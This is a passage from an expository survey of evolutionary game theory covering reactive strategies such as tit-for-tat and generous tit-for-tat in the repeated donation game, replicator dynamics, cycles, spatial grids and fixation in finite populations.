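The last row does not show final outcomes. In the reactive case, these paths all reach the left-hand edge, where p = 0, and would move down to ALLD if they continued. Some paths in the larger family would probably also move on. The comparison still shows that paths reach equalizers much less often when players take their own last move into account, and that neither full cooperation nor full defection dominates even when the cost of helping is low.

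The paths in the larger family are also less orderly. A reactive population's cooperation rate either rises throughout or falls throughout. LaPorte and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold for counting strategies, which depend only on how many of the two players cooperated in the last round. One population started with a strategy that cooperates with probability 0.6 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after one player cooperated and 0 after mutual defection. Its cooperation rate rose from zero, fell, then climbed to 100%. Another population's rate rose and fell repeatedly before settling at an intermediate level. In this family, we can't tell where the population will stop just because cooperation is increasing.

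Strategies that resist small changes are also no longer the same as Nash equilibria. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and the residents always cooperate after mutual cooperation, never cooperate after a round in which only the other player cooperated, and cooperate with probability 0.8 after either of the other two outcomes. The residents earn 2 per round with each other.

A mutant who follows the same rule but occasionally defects after mutual cooperation loses about 0.6 on balance each time it does so. It first exploits the resident for about five rounds on average, but the two then fall into mutual defection, and the resident may be the exploiter when they leave it. An ALLD player, however, gets help 80% of the time and earns 2.4 per round. The strategy is therefore safe from small mutations but not from large ones. LaPorte and colleagues conclude that more strategies can maintain cooperation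 if mutants resemble their parents than if any mutant can appear.

### Running evolution backwards

LaPorte and colleagues also found that every path in the donation game has a counterpart that runs in the opposite direction. We can see why by transforming the payoffs, which are R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0 when b = 3 and c = 1:

1. Change the sign of each payoff to get −2, 1, −3 and 0. Strategies that used to do better now do worse, so every path runs backwards.
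2. Add 2 to each payoff to get 0, 3, −1 and 2. This leaves the paths alone, because selection depends only on differences in payoff.
3. Swap the names of cooperation and defection. The payoffs are again 2, −1, 3 and 0.

We are back at the original game, but evolution's paths are reversed and the strategies are renamed. A reactive player who cooperated with probability p after cooperation and q after defection now does so with probabilities 1 − q and 1 − p. So if evolution carries a population from strategy A to strategy B, it also carries one from the renamed B to the renamed A. Balabanova and colleagues proved that this symmetry holds for players who remember any fixed number of rounds.

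In the square, the renaming reflects each strategy across the line p + q = 1, which runs from TFT to reverse tit-for-tat. Each arc around TFT is its own mirror image, and reversing the direction turns attracting points into repelling ones. This is why equalizers attract on one side of the line and repel on the other. On the edges, the defectors between (0, 0) and (1/3, 0) attract, while their mirror images, the overgenerous strategies between (1, 2/3) and (1, 1), repel. Partners also attract, and their mirror images, the strategies on the bottom edge with p between 1/3 and 1, repel.

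The symmetry holds only in additive games. With Axelrod's payoffs, the equations of Mandal and colleagues give a curved border between rising and falling cooperation, from (1/4, 0) to (1, 1/3). If the symmetry held, the curve would end at (1, 3/4), the mirror image of (1/4, 0).

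## Which mixtures of defectors, tit-for-tat and generous players are stable?

Adaptive dynamics describes a population whose members all use nearly the same strategy. When a population contains very different strategies, such as those of defectors, strict reciprocators and generous players, the replicator equation tracks how their shares change. It never introduces a new strategy, so the outcome depends on which strategies are present at the start and how common each one is.

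### Generous players against defectors

Suppose a population contains only ALLD and one generous strategy, (1, q), and plays an endless donation game without errors. A generous player earns b − c per round with another generous player and loses cq to a defector. A defector earns bq from a generous player and nothing from another defector. If d is the share of defectors, the generous players earn (1 − d)(b − c) − dcq on average and the defectors earn (1 − d)bq. The two are equal when

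d = [b(1 − q) − c] / [b(1 − q) − c + cq].

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, this gives d = 50%. If 40% of the players are defectors, the generous players earn 1.0 and the defectors 0.9, so the generous players spread until no defectors are left. If 60% are defectors, the generous players earn 0.5 and the defectors 0.6, so the generous players die out. The 50% mixture is therefore unstable, while a population of only generous players or only defectors is stable.

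| Generosity (q) | A lone defector earns | Defectors the population can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 94% |
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 2/3 | 2.0 | none |

A lone defector cannot invade a population whose generosity q is below the threshold of 2/3. But if 30% of the players switched to defection at once, a population with q = 1/2 would recover and one with q = 0.6 would collapse. The share of defectors a population can withstand shrinks as q rises toward the threshold.

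With the same numbers and q = 1/3, generous players must make up more than 25% of the population to displace defectors. TFT players need far fewer. In an endless game with 1% errors, Sigmund's formula for the unstable mixture of TFT and ALLD gives a TFT share of about 1%.

### Which pairs can coexist

LaPorte and Nowak's inequality gives the condition for a rare mutant to spread among the residents. We can find what happens to a mixture of any two reactive strategies by applying it twice, with each strategy in turn as the mutant. The result depends on which of the two has r above c/b, so that cooperating with it is advantageous, and on which cooperates more with its own kind.

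| Strategies with r above c/b | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The more cooperative strategy takes over | TFT and (1, 0.3), with errors |
| Neither | The less cooperative strategy takes over | ALLC and ALLD |
| Only the more cooperative one | Either can take over, depending on the starting shares | (1, 0.3) and ALLD |
| Only the less cooperative one | The two coexist in a stable mixture | TFT and ALLC, with errors |

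A stable mixture of two strategies needs one that retaliates strongly and one that forgives too much. With 1% errors, TFT and ALLC settle at about 1% TFT and 99% ALLC. If TFT is more common than this, its players earn less than ALLC players because they retaliate against each other's mistakes, and if it is rarer, they earn more because they defect after ALLC players' mistakes. This mixture is stable only while there are no defectors, because an ALLD player would earn 2.93 per round in it while everyone else earns 1.98.

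### A test for larger mixtures

Mixtures of many reactive strategies are easier to analyse in the donation game. As we saw, one mistake between two players with responsiveness r leads to 1/(1 − r) defections on average. We can call this number the strategy's chain length. It is 1 for ALLD and ALLC, 2 for (1, 1/2), 3 for (1, 1/3) and 50 for TFT with 1% errors.

Let g be the difference between the population's average chain length and b/(b − c), which is 1.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. The payoff formula and the replicator equation together give

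dg/dt = g × (M − φ),

where φ is the population's average payoff and M is what the average would be if all players met only their own kind. Since g is a factor in its own rate of change, it can approach zero but never cross it. A population that starts with an average chain length above 1.5 stays above 1.5, so ALLD can never take it over. A population that starts below 1.5 stays below it, so no strategy with r above 1/3 can ever take over.

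This reproduces the earlier results. Half the players must use (1, 1/2) to bring the average up to 1.5 among defectors, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The required share is a quarter for (1, 1/3) and only 1% for TFT. Long chains of retaliation lower the payoffs when two TFT players meet, but they also make TFT good at driving out defectors.

### Cycles without a winner

Populations above this line need not settle down. Sigmund worked out what happens when ALLC, ALLD and TFT compete, first without errors. In the die game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a few defectors enter a population of TFT and ALLC players. There are three possible outcomes:

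- If more than 40% of the players use TFT, the defectors die out immediately.
- If between 10% and 40% use TFT, the defectors spread at first by exploiting ALLC players. TFT's share also grows, however, until the defectors meet mostly TFT players and die out.
- If fewer than 10% use TFT, the defectors take over.

A failed invasion of the second kind leaves the population with more TFT players than before. Without invasions, neutral drift can reduce the share of TFT to below 10%. Sigmund concludes that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough.

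With errors, TFT no longer ties with ALLC, and the shares of the three strategies can cycle indefinitely. TFT spreads among defectors, ALLC among TFT players, and ALLD among ALLC players. In an endless game with 1% errors, there is a fixed mixture of about 33% ALLC, 33% ALLD and 34% TFT, in which everyone earns about 1 per round. A population that starts away from this mixture circles it, and selection neither returns the population to the mixture nor drives it further away. If TFT's share is below about 1%, ALLD takes over instead.

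Cycles in shorter games involve fewer defectors. In the die game with 1% errors, the fixed mixture has 56% ALLC, 41% TFT and only 3% ALLD. The kind of error matters too. If players sometimes fail to help but never help by accident, cooperation disappears in an endless game and the population becomes a mixture of TFT players and defectors.

In 1989, Nowak and Sigmund found stable mixtures, multiple equilibria and cycles when they applied the replicator equation to two, three and four stochastic strategies in a game with a fixed chance of another round. Some of the cycles were periodic attractors, which draw in nearby populations. Others were heteroclinic cycles, in which the population moves from near one uniform state to near the next in a repeating sequence. When a heteroclinic cycle attracts nearby populations, they stay longer near each state than they did near the one before, so a population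 may look settled for a long time before it changes again.

Periodic attractors differ from the circles in Sigmund's model, where every starting point has its own cycle and no cycle attracts its neighbours. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports a theorem that the replicator equation with three strategies has no isolated cycles, so a periodic attractor needs at least four. Changing the equation removes this restriction. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation and a small cost of playing TFT to the model with ALLC, ALLD and TFT. They found that the population settles into a periodic attractor for some mutation rates and costs. *Oscillations in the evolution of reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1989) described the dynamics of such mixtures as highly complex and unpredictable.

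### The 1992 simulation

Nowak and Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992) used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in an infinitely repeated game. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves's *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2018), Nowak and Sigmund picked 99 strategies at random from the square, added (0.99, 0.01), and gave all 100 equal shares.

Without a strategy close to TFT, most runs ended with the strategy closest to ALLD taking over. Runs that included one began the same way, with defectors exploiting players who cooperated too readily. But as those players disappeared, the defectors increasingly met each other and earned little. The near-TFT strategy, by then rare, spread and displaced them. It then lost ground to more generous strategies, and evolution stopped at the one closest to (1, 1/3). Nowak and Sigmund called TFT the pivot of this process rather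 than its aim.

Grim repeated the experiment with 121 strategies spaced 0.1 apart, replacing probabilities of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. TFT had nearly eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Then (0.99, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.99, 0.3) became dominant in turn, each before the next began to rise. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a similar run with 225 strategies, which passed through generosity levels of 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29 and ended at 0.36.

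The chain-length test suggests why the 1992 runs turned out so differently with and without a near-TFT strategy, although it doesn't apply exactly to Axelrod's payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the average chain length of Grim's 121 strategies is 1.79 when they all start with equal shares. Without the near-TFT strategy (0.99, 0.01), it is 1.39, below the critical value of 1.5.

The generous strategies barely survive the early phase. In Grim's run, (0.99, 0.1) fell to a hundredth of its initial share before recovering, (0.99, 0.2) to less than a millionth, and (0.99, 0.3) to less than a trillionth. A strategy can recover from any share above zero under the replicator equation, but in a real population it is extinct once its share amounts to less than one individual. Grim estimated that (0.99, 0.3) would survive only in a population of hundreds of trillions. In a smaller one,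 mutation would have to bring it back.

Grim points out that an error-free tit-for-tat would have stopped the process early, because generous strategies can only tie with it. Sigmund told Discover magazine that the trend towards generous cooperation should not be considered the usual outcome.

### Three strategies, worked out exactly

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves set out to prove the 1992 result in a simpler case. They kept the three strategies that mattered most in the simulation: ALLD, an almost-TFT strategy with small error probabilities, and a generous strategy (1, q). Their results hold for any starting shares, as long as the errors are small enough and q is not too close to zero.

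An unstable mixture of almost-TFT and ALLD exists at every level of generosity, and almost-TFT makes up only a tiny part of it. The other fixed mixtures depend on q. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they all change at the generosity threshold of 2/3:

- Below 2/3, there is also an unstable mixture of generous players and defectors, the one calculated at the start of this section. A boundary runs between the two unstable mixtures. On one side of it the generous strategy eliminates both of the others, and on the other side ALLD does.
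- Above 2/3, the mixture of generous players and defectors disappears, since defectors now do better at any share. Two others take its place: a mixture of almost-TFT and the generous strategy, which is stable as long as there are no defectors, and a mixture of all three strategies. The calculations of Núñez Rodríguez and Neves suggest that populations circle around this last mixture indefinitely, as in Sigmund's model, but they did not prove it.

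With Axelrod's payoffs, the generous strategy can eliminate both defectors and almost-TFT up to a generosity of about 1/3. Between about 1/3 and 1/2, it can no longer eliminate almost-TFT, and the two coexist in a stable mixture after the defectors have gone. Above 1/2, a population of only generous players can no longer resist defectors. At a generosity slightly above 1/2, a mixture of all three strategies appears and seems to be stable.

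This explains why the 1992 simulation stopped at a generosity near 1/3. More generous strategies replace almost-TFT completely only below that level. The run with 225 strategies could overshoot to 0.36 without harm because defectors can't invade such a population until generosity reaches 1/2. The donation game has no such margin for error, because the two thresholds are equal.

The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* show that the population can cycle when the available strategy closest to the optimum lies past the limit. ALLD rises again, TFT replaces it, more generous strategies replace TFT, and the cycle repeats. The notes also report runs in which a small mutation rate kept rare strategies from disappearing. Depending on the payoffs and the number of strategies, several strategies coexisted in some runs, and TFT failed to hold back ALLD in others.

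Núñez Rodríguez and Neves give an example with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, in which the population starts with 76% defectors, 18% almost-TFT players and 6% generous players with q = 0.4. Almost-TFT grows until it makes up nearly the whole population, and then the generous strategy replaces it. With the same payoffs and a generosity between 2/3 and 3/4, the proof shows that ALLD wins from almost every starting point. Too much generosity can therefore prevent cooperation even when TFT players are present.

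### Does the number of strategies decide the winner?

Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, argued that generous tit-for-tat wins only if there are not too many available strategies, and that the limit depends on the version of the replicator equation. They used Axelrod's payoffs and started with equal shares of strategies on an evenly spaced square grid with d intervals per side. They compared Taylor's form of the equation, which uses the difference between a strategy's payoff and the average payoff, with Maynard Smith's, which also divides this difference by the average. Each form has a continuous version, in which shares change smoothly, and a discrete version, in which they change in steps.

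Generous strategies won up to d = 13 under the continuous version of Taylor's equation and the discrete version of Maynard Smith's, but only up to d = 6 under the continuous version of Maynard Smith's. On finer grids, ALLD won. The discrete version of Taylor's equation gave meaningless results because the shares diverged.

The two continuous versions must end in the same place if they start with the same shares. One divides every rate of change by the same positive number, which changes how fast the population moves but not the path it follows. *Evolutionary games on graphs* makes the same point about the two forms. The gap between 6 and 13 therefore probably comes from numerical error. Júnior and colleagues solved the equations to a precision of one part in 100,000, and the strategies that eventually win can become much rarer than that before they recover.

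The effect of the number of strategies is real, at least for some payoffs. When all strategies start with equal shares, a finer grid gives near-TFT a smaller share. The chain-length test shows what this does in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and probabilities evenly spaced between 0.01 and 0.99:

| Strategies on the grid | Average chain length | Can ALLD take over? |
|---|---|---|
| 121 | 1.77 | No |
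| 361 | 1.51 | No |
| 400 | 1.496 | Yes |
| 441 | 1.48 | Yes |
| Very many | 1.33 | Yes |

The test gives the same results for both continuous versions and for Maynard Smith's discrete version, as long as all payoffs are positive. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff ensures this.

But a large number of strategies doesn't always favour defection. The critical chain length is b/(b − c), which falls as the benefit b grows relative to the cost c. If the benefit is five times the cost, the critical length is 1.25, which is below the average for even the finest grid, so ALLD can't take over however many strategies there are. The objection therefore shows that the 1992 result depended on giving near-TFT one share in a hundred, which would be too little at some payoffs and more than enough at others.

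Generosity won in the simulation with 225 strategies, which used the same payoffs and Maynard Smith's discrete version. The simulation's size is right at the limit Júnior and colleagues found. Their formula gives 225 strategies at d = 13, although the grid as they define it would have only 196.

They also ran a smaller contest in which each player had at least a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what a pure strategy prescribes. The four strategies represented ALLD (0.1, 0.1), ALLC (0.9, 0.9), TFT (0.9, 0.1) and GTFT (0.9, 0.3). About 82% of the starting mixtures led to a population with 87% GTFT and 13% ALLC, and the rest led to ALLD. When the researchers added a fifth strategy, GTFT still won in most cases, but sometimes the new strategy won and occasionally ALLD did.

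### Players who meet only their neighbours

The replicator equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Grim dropped this assumption and placed players on a 100 × 100 grid, where they played only against their neighbours. After each generation, a player copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had outscored it. Grim used Axelrod's payoffs, so the results can be compared with the well-mixed generosity of 1/3.

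In Grim's first experiment, all 121 strategies started at random positions on the grid. Where generosity emerged, the winner was usually only slightly generous, (0.99, 0.1). Small groups of these generous players could beat their neighbours directly, so they didn't need TFT to eliminate the defectors first. But each strategy began with only about 80 of the 10,000 players, and the more generous strategies often died out in the first few generations.

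Grim then gave strategies more than one chance. In the second experiment, only eight strategies competed at a time, and whenever one died out, a randomly chosen strategy took its place on an eighth of the grid. The population almost always settled at a generosity between 0.4 and 0.6, with traces of other strategies. In the third experiment, a cluster of six players with a random strategy appeared in each generation, and (0.99, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.6) usually came to dominate. Both are more generous than the strategies that win in a well-mixed population, and 0.6 is above 1/2, the level at which ALLD can invade a well-mixed population.

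On the grid, a small cluster of players with a new strategy can succeed where a single player fails. GTFT with q = 1/3 resists any lone mutant, but a cluster of four players with q = 1/2 can take over completely. Players in a cluster meet mostly their own kind, so what a strategy earns against itself matters more than in a well-mixed population. Generous players do well against each other because they recover quickly from mistakes. Defectors do badly because they soon have only each other to exploit.

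Grim also tested which strategies could withstand invasion by small clusters. No strategy could stop every kind of cluster from growing, but strategies more generous than GTFT, with q above 1/3 and up to about 2/3, seemed safe from complete takeover. Grim called the strategy at this upper limit "bending over backwards". Its generosity is twice the well-mixed value for the same payoffs. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 also has a threshold of 2/3, but the match is a coincidence because the payoffs are different.

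These limits come from a computer survey of particular cluster shapes, not from a proof. Some of the patterns also depended on all players updating at once. They broke down when only a random quarter or half of the players updated in each generation, but more generous strategies still seemed to have an advantage.

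## How often does a finite population cooperate?

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which a strategy that earns less than average always becomes rarer. In a finite population, players sometimes copy someone who earns less than they do, so a strategy can take over by chance even though it earns less than the one it replaces. If new strategies keep appearing, the population never settles permanently on one strategy, so we ask what share of the time it spends cooperating.

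### The chance that a mutant takes over

In a common model of copying, a player picks someone else at random and compares payoffs. If the other person earns d more per round, the player copies them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). The selection strength, β, sets how much payoffs matter, and at β = 0 they make no difference. At β = 1, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who earns 1 more per round and a 27% chance of copying someone who earns 1 less.

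Suppose that one mutant appears among N players, and no other mutant appears until the first has either died out or taken over. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability, ρ. Let d₁ be the mutants' payoff minus the residents' payoff when there is one mutant, d₂ the difference when there are two, and so on. With k mutants, their number falls by one e^(−βdₖ) times as often as it rises by one. Multiplying these ratios together gives the formula in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*:

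ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd₁) + e^(−β(d₁+d₂)) + … + e^(−β(d₁+…+dₙ₋₁))), where n = N.

If the mutant always earns the same as the residents, every term in the denominator is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection favours a mutant if ρ is higher than this neutral value.

In the die game with b = 3 and c = 1, averaged over the six expected rounds, TFT earns 2 per round with TFT and −1/6 with ALLD, while ALLD earns 1/2 with TFT and 0 with ALLD. A single TFT player among nine defectors therefore earns −0.17 on average and each defector earns 0.06, so d₁ = −0.22. The difference is −0.04 with two TFT players and +0.15 with three, and it rises to 1.26 with nine. At β = 1, the denominator of ρ is 6.3, so ρ is 16%, compared with a neutral value of 10%.

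In the opposite case, a single defector replaces nine TFT players 0.15% of the time, whereas a single defector would never take over an infinite population of TFT players.

### How a few tit-for-tat players replace defectors

A lone TFT player does worse than the defectors around it, so TFT must first become more common by luck. In a population of 100, a defector who compares payoffs with the only TFT player still copies it 46% of the time, because their payoffs differ only slightly. If a few defectors happen to copy TFT, the TFT players start to meet each other, and they gain far more from each such meeting than they lose to defectors.

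The formula gives these results for the die game at β = 1:

| Population size | TFT players needed to earn more than defectors | Chance that one TFT mutant takes over | Neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16% | 10% |
| 100 | 12 | 2.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 102 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

In the population of 100, TFT has a 15% chance of taking over if it reaches five players and a 50% chance if it reaches twelve. In the population of 1,000, TFT has to grow to about a hundred players against selection, which almost never happens.

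Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), found that cooperation gets started most easily in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage. With only two players in the die game, for example, the TFT player has a 34% chance of taking over, compared with 50% if neither strategy had an advantage.

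They also proved a rule for weak selection in a large population. Suppose each of two strategies is the better reply to itself, so that an infinite population has an unstable mixture of the two. Selection then favours a single mutant replacing the residents if the mutant's share in that mixture is below one third. TFT meets this condition in the die game, where its share is 10%. For a generous strategy (1, q) facing ALLD in an endless game, the condition is q < 0.4 when b = 3 and c = 1. Strategies with q between 0.4 and 2/3 can resist defectors once they are established, but selection does not help them replace defectors.

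Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. It requires that a lone mutant earn less than the residents and have a fixation probability below 1/N. In the die game, ALLD meets the first condition against TFT but fails the second in populations of 10 or 100.

### The cycle of cooperation and defection

TFT does not last either. Without errors, an ALLC mutant takes over by neutral drift with probability 1/N, and defectors can then invade. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* that populations with these three strategies cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back.

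The steps happen at very different speeds. With 100 players in the die game and β = 1, a mutant has the following chances of taking over:

- A TFT mutant replaces ALLD 2.1% of the time.
- An ALLC mutant replaces TFT 1% of the time.
- An ALLD mutant replaces ALLC 64% of the time.

The probability that a defector replaces TFT directly is far below one in a billion billion, so cooperation almost always ends after the population has moved from TFT to ALLC.

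These chances determine how much of its time the population spends with each strategy. If the other two strategies are equally likely to appear as mutants, a population of 100 uses TFT 68% of the time, ALLD 31% and ALLC 1%. Imhof and colleagues found that the long-run average can be concentrated entirely on TFT. This is surprising because ALLD is the only one of the three that does strictly better against itself than either of the others does against it.

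But the result depends on the population size. With 1,000 players, the same calculation puts the population at ALLD 99.7% of the time, because TFT so rarely becomes established. Tkadlec and colleagues proved a similar result for ALLD, ALLC and a generous strategy. When mutations are very rare, a large population spends almost all its time at ALLD, whatever the cost of cooperating and the level of generosity.

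Chance can also keep the population cycling when all three strategies are present. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) explains the cycles in the 2005 simulations mathematically as quasi-cycles, which are oscillations that random fluctuations sustain.

When all reactive strategies are available, players with strategies close to TFT replace the defectors, and generosity then drifts upwards. Defectors can return once generosity passes the threshold, before the population reaches ALLC.

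### Drawing mutants from the whole square

In 2010 Imhof and Nowak introduced a way to simulate this for every reactive strategy. It assumes that mutations are so rare that each mutant has died out or taken over before the next one appears:

1. Everyone uses the same strategy, the resident.
2. One player switches to a strategy drawn at random from the whole square.
3. The computer calculates the mutant's fixation probability.
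4. With that probability, the mutant becomes the new resident. Otherwise it dies out and the old resident stays.
5. The process repeats from step 2, often millions of times, and the researchers average the cooperation rates of all the residents along the way.

In this version, players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs instead of copying each other, so ratios of fitness replace the exponentials in the formula. A mutant can have any strategy in the square, unlike in adaptive dynamics. A population of defectors can therefore jump to a strategy near TFT, and defectors can replace cooperators without intermediate steps.

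LaPorte and Nowak report that populations in these simulations spend most of their time near ALLD and GTFT, and that GTFT is the most successful strategy when c/b is below 1/4. Imhof and Nowak also left out particular strategies and found that TFT is only a weak catalyst for cooperation, while ALLC is a strong catalyst for defection.

LaPorte and Nowak then solved a simpler version exactly. In it, a mutant replaces the residents whenever it earns more against them than they earn against each other, and occasionally a mutant takes over regardless of payoff. If we consider only strategies with p above q, the result follows from areas in the square. Whatever strategy the residents play, the next mutant that beats them lies in the cooperative region, where selection favours more cooperation, with probability (1 − c/b)².

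With b = 3 and c = 1, this probability is 4/9. Steps towards defection are therefore slightly more common than steps towards cooperation, and defection wins in the long run as random replacements become rarer. The two kinds of step are equally common when the probability is 1/2, which happens at c/b ≈ 0.293, so the benefit must be at least about 3.4 times the cost for cooperation to win. With all reactive strategies and a random replacement once in 10,000 mutants, c/b must be below about 0.225.

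Populations cooperate more than this in other simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players who compared their average payoffs, with β = 1 and games averaging 1,000 rounds. The players cooperated 52% of the time when the benefit was three times the cost and 98% when it was ten times the cost. The simpler version probably underestimates cooperation because TFT players who start at a disadvantage can never replace defectors by luck.

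The result also depends on how many past payoffs players remember when they decide whom to copy. When they compared only the payoffs from their last round, cooperation fell to 37% and 51%, and raising the benefit beyond about five times the cost no longer increased it. Comparing a single round made defectors harder to dislodge and cooperative populations less robust. In the case with the higher benefit, an ALLD population withstood 798 mutants on average, compared with 159 when players used average payoffs. But players who remembered their last two or three payoffs cooperated almost as often as those who remembered all of them.

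### Does it help to remember one's own last move?

Baek and colleagues compared reactive strategies with strategies that also depend on the player's own last move, again with 100 players and rare mutations. They first tested the four corners of the square. With a small error rate, a TFT mutant took over an ALLD population 1.3% of the time, slightly more than the 1% expected of a neutral mutant. But TFT did not last, because errors give ALLC mutants an advantage among TFT players. In the long run, the population used ALLD 61.9% of the time.

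ALLD came out ahead because it is the hardest of these strategies to displace. It takes two TFT players to gain an advantage over defectors, but one ALLC player is enough against TFT players, and one defector is enough against ALLC players.

Allowing reactive strategies to cooperate with probabilities between 0 and 1 increased cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible. It did not help players who also used their own last move. When the cost was low, the deterministic strategy Pavlov (also called win-stay, lose-shift) already worked best for them, and the population used Pavlov 26% of the time and ALLD 11%. At a higher cost, it used Pavlov 8% of the time and ALLD 27%. Remembering their own last move usually increased cooperation, while randomness sometimes reduced it.

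### Why more mutation can mean more cooperation

Researchers often assume that mutations are rare because this makes simulations much faster, but people in experiments try new strategies far more often than this assumption allows. Tkadlec and colleagues therefore simulated populations of 100 and 200 players who all updated their strategies every generation, with β = 10. The mutation rate is the probability that a player picks a random strategy instead of considering whether to copy another player.

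The best mutation rate for reactive strategies in a population of 100 was between 1% and 3%, so one to three players picked a random strategy in each generation. At a rate of 1%, populations of 100 and 200 cooperated often even when c/b was above 1/2. With very rare mutations, populations hardly cooperated at such high costs.

When the mutation rate was so high that everyone chose at random, players cooperated half the time. As the rate fell, cooperation dropped to almost zero, jumped to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 10%, and fell again as the rate approached 0.01%.

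To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues studied a population with only ALLD, ALLC and the generous strategy (1, 0.1), at c/b = 0.7. When all three were equally common, the players cooperated 57% of the time. ALLD earned the most in this mixture, so cooperation fell when selection began to matter. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, the generous strategy dominated and cooperation was about 90%. Below about 0.4%, almost everyone defected almost all the time. Without ALLC, neither the drop nor the later rise appeared, so the pattern depends on drift towards ALLC.

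Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding reciprocators to a population of defectors, so they reach the number they need more often than if each had to spread on its own. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, which gives generous players an advantage over ALLC players. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and 2% of the players are defectors. Someone using (1, 0.1) loses 0.1 per round to each defector, while an ALLC player loses 1. The generous player therefore earns about 0.018 more per round on average, enough to oppose the drift towards ALLC. Sigmund had reached a similar conclusion about cooperators who face frequent invasions, and here mutation supplies the invaders.

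### Large populations with frequent mutation

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this approach to much larger populations. The players used either memory-one strategies, which unlike reactive strategies also depend on the player's own last move, or memory-two strategies, which have sixteen probabilities of cooperating (one for each outcome of the last two rounds).

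In each generation, every player chose one random partner for an endless repeated game, so a player took part in two games on average. Everyone then either picked a random strategy or considered copying a random member of the population, based on total payoffs. Earlier simulations had everyone play everyone else, which is slow in large populations. With only a few games per player, Nowak could simulate up to 100,000 players, and raising the number of partners from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Players knew their payoffs from whole games. This gave them much more information than the last-round payoffs that reduced cooperation in the study by Glynatsi and colleagues.

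In the donation game, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 players with memory-one strategies reached high levels of cooperation at cost-to-benefit ratios up to 0.997. With a benefit of 3, the cost at that ratio is 2.991, so two players who always cooperate earn only 0.009 each per round, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2.991 more. Cooperation collapsed between ratios of 0.997 and 0.998, and the larger populations cooperated more as the ratio approached this limit.

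Population size also made a large difference in other cases. At a ratio of 0.95, players with memory-two strategies cooperated 54% of the time in a population of 100, 97% in one of 1,000 and 99% in one of 10,000. At 0.99, with memory-one strategies and β = 10, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500 and rose to about 91% in a population of 100,000.

This is the opposite of the result for rare mutations, where large populations of TFT players and defectors got stuck in defection. The results differ because frequent mutations produce more mutants. At a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 1,000 gets ten mutants each generation, so reciprocators don't have to start from a single player.

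Nowak varied the mutation rate at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population was in a cooperative state more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.03% and 4%. With 100 players, that share was much lower even at its peak, which came at a mutation rate of about 1.4%. At mutation rates above roughly 5%, random choices overwhelmed selection in the large population, and cooperation settled at an intermediate level.

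Selection can also be too strong for cooperation. With 100 players and β = 10,000, the population cooperated at most about 15% of the time at any mutation rate. To escape defection, some players must copy a strategy that is doing slightly worse, and very strong selection prevents this.

### Why diversity protects only large populations

Nowak also measured how long the population stayed in each state, using β = 10. In populations of every size, spells of defection lasted around 100,000 generations or more when mutations were very rare, but only a few hundred generations at a mutation rate of about 0.5%.

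The effect of mutation on how long spells of cooperation lasted depended on population size. With 100 players, more mutation always made the spells shorter. With 1,000 players, they lasted longest at a mutation rate of about 0.03%, averaging around 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutations. With 500 players, the spells got shorter at first and then longer again as the mutation rate rose, but they never quite regained their original length.

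Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift into being too lenient. Mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies, including some that exploit lenient players. This gives stricter players a small advantage, which chance can easily outweigh in a small population. Random fluctuations have less effect in a large population, so there the advantage prevents much of the drift. Mutation can also end a cooperative spell by introducing several defectors at once, which is more dangerous when they make up a larger share of the population.

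### Mutations that favour extreme probabilities

The results for large populations depend on how mutants are generated. In most of these simulations, Nowak set each of a mutant's probabilities to 0.0001 or 0.9999, with a one-third chance of each, and otherwise drew it uniformly from the range between them. When every probability was drawn uniformly, as in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, few games reached the maximum payoff.

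Useful strategies are mostly close to the edges of the strategy space, where an even draw rarely finds them. An even draw produces a strategy with all four probabilities within 0.01 of TFT's about once in 100 million mutants, while the biased draw produces one about once in 80. These figures exaggerate how much the bias speeds up the search, because other strategies can also start cooperation.

It is less clear how the bias affects the level of cooperation in the very long run. The runs that varied it lasted only a million generations, and the even draw may have been too slow to find the right strategies in that time. Mutation increased cooperation without any bias in the smaller populations that Tkadlec and colleagues simulated, but the results for very high costs in large populations depend on the bias.

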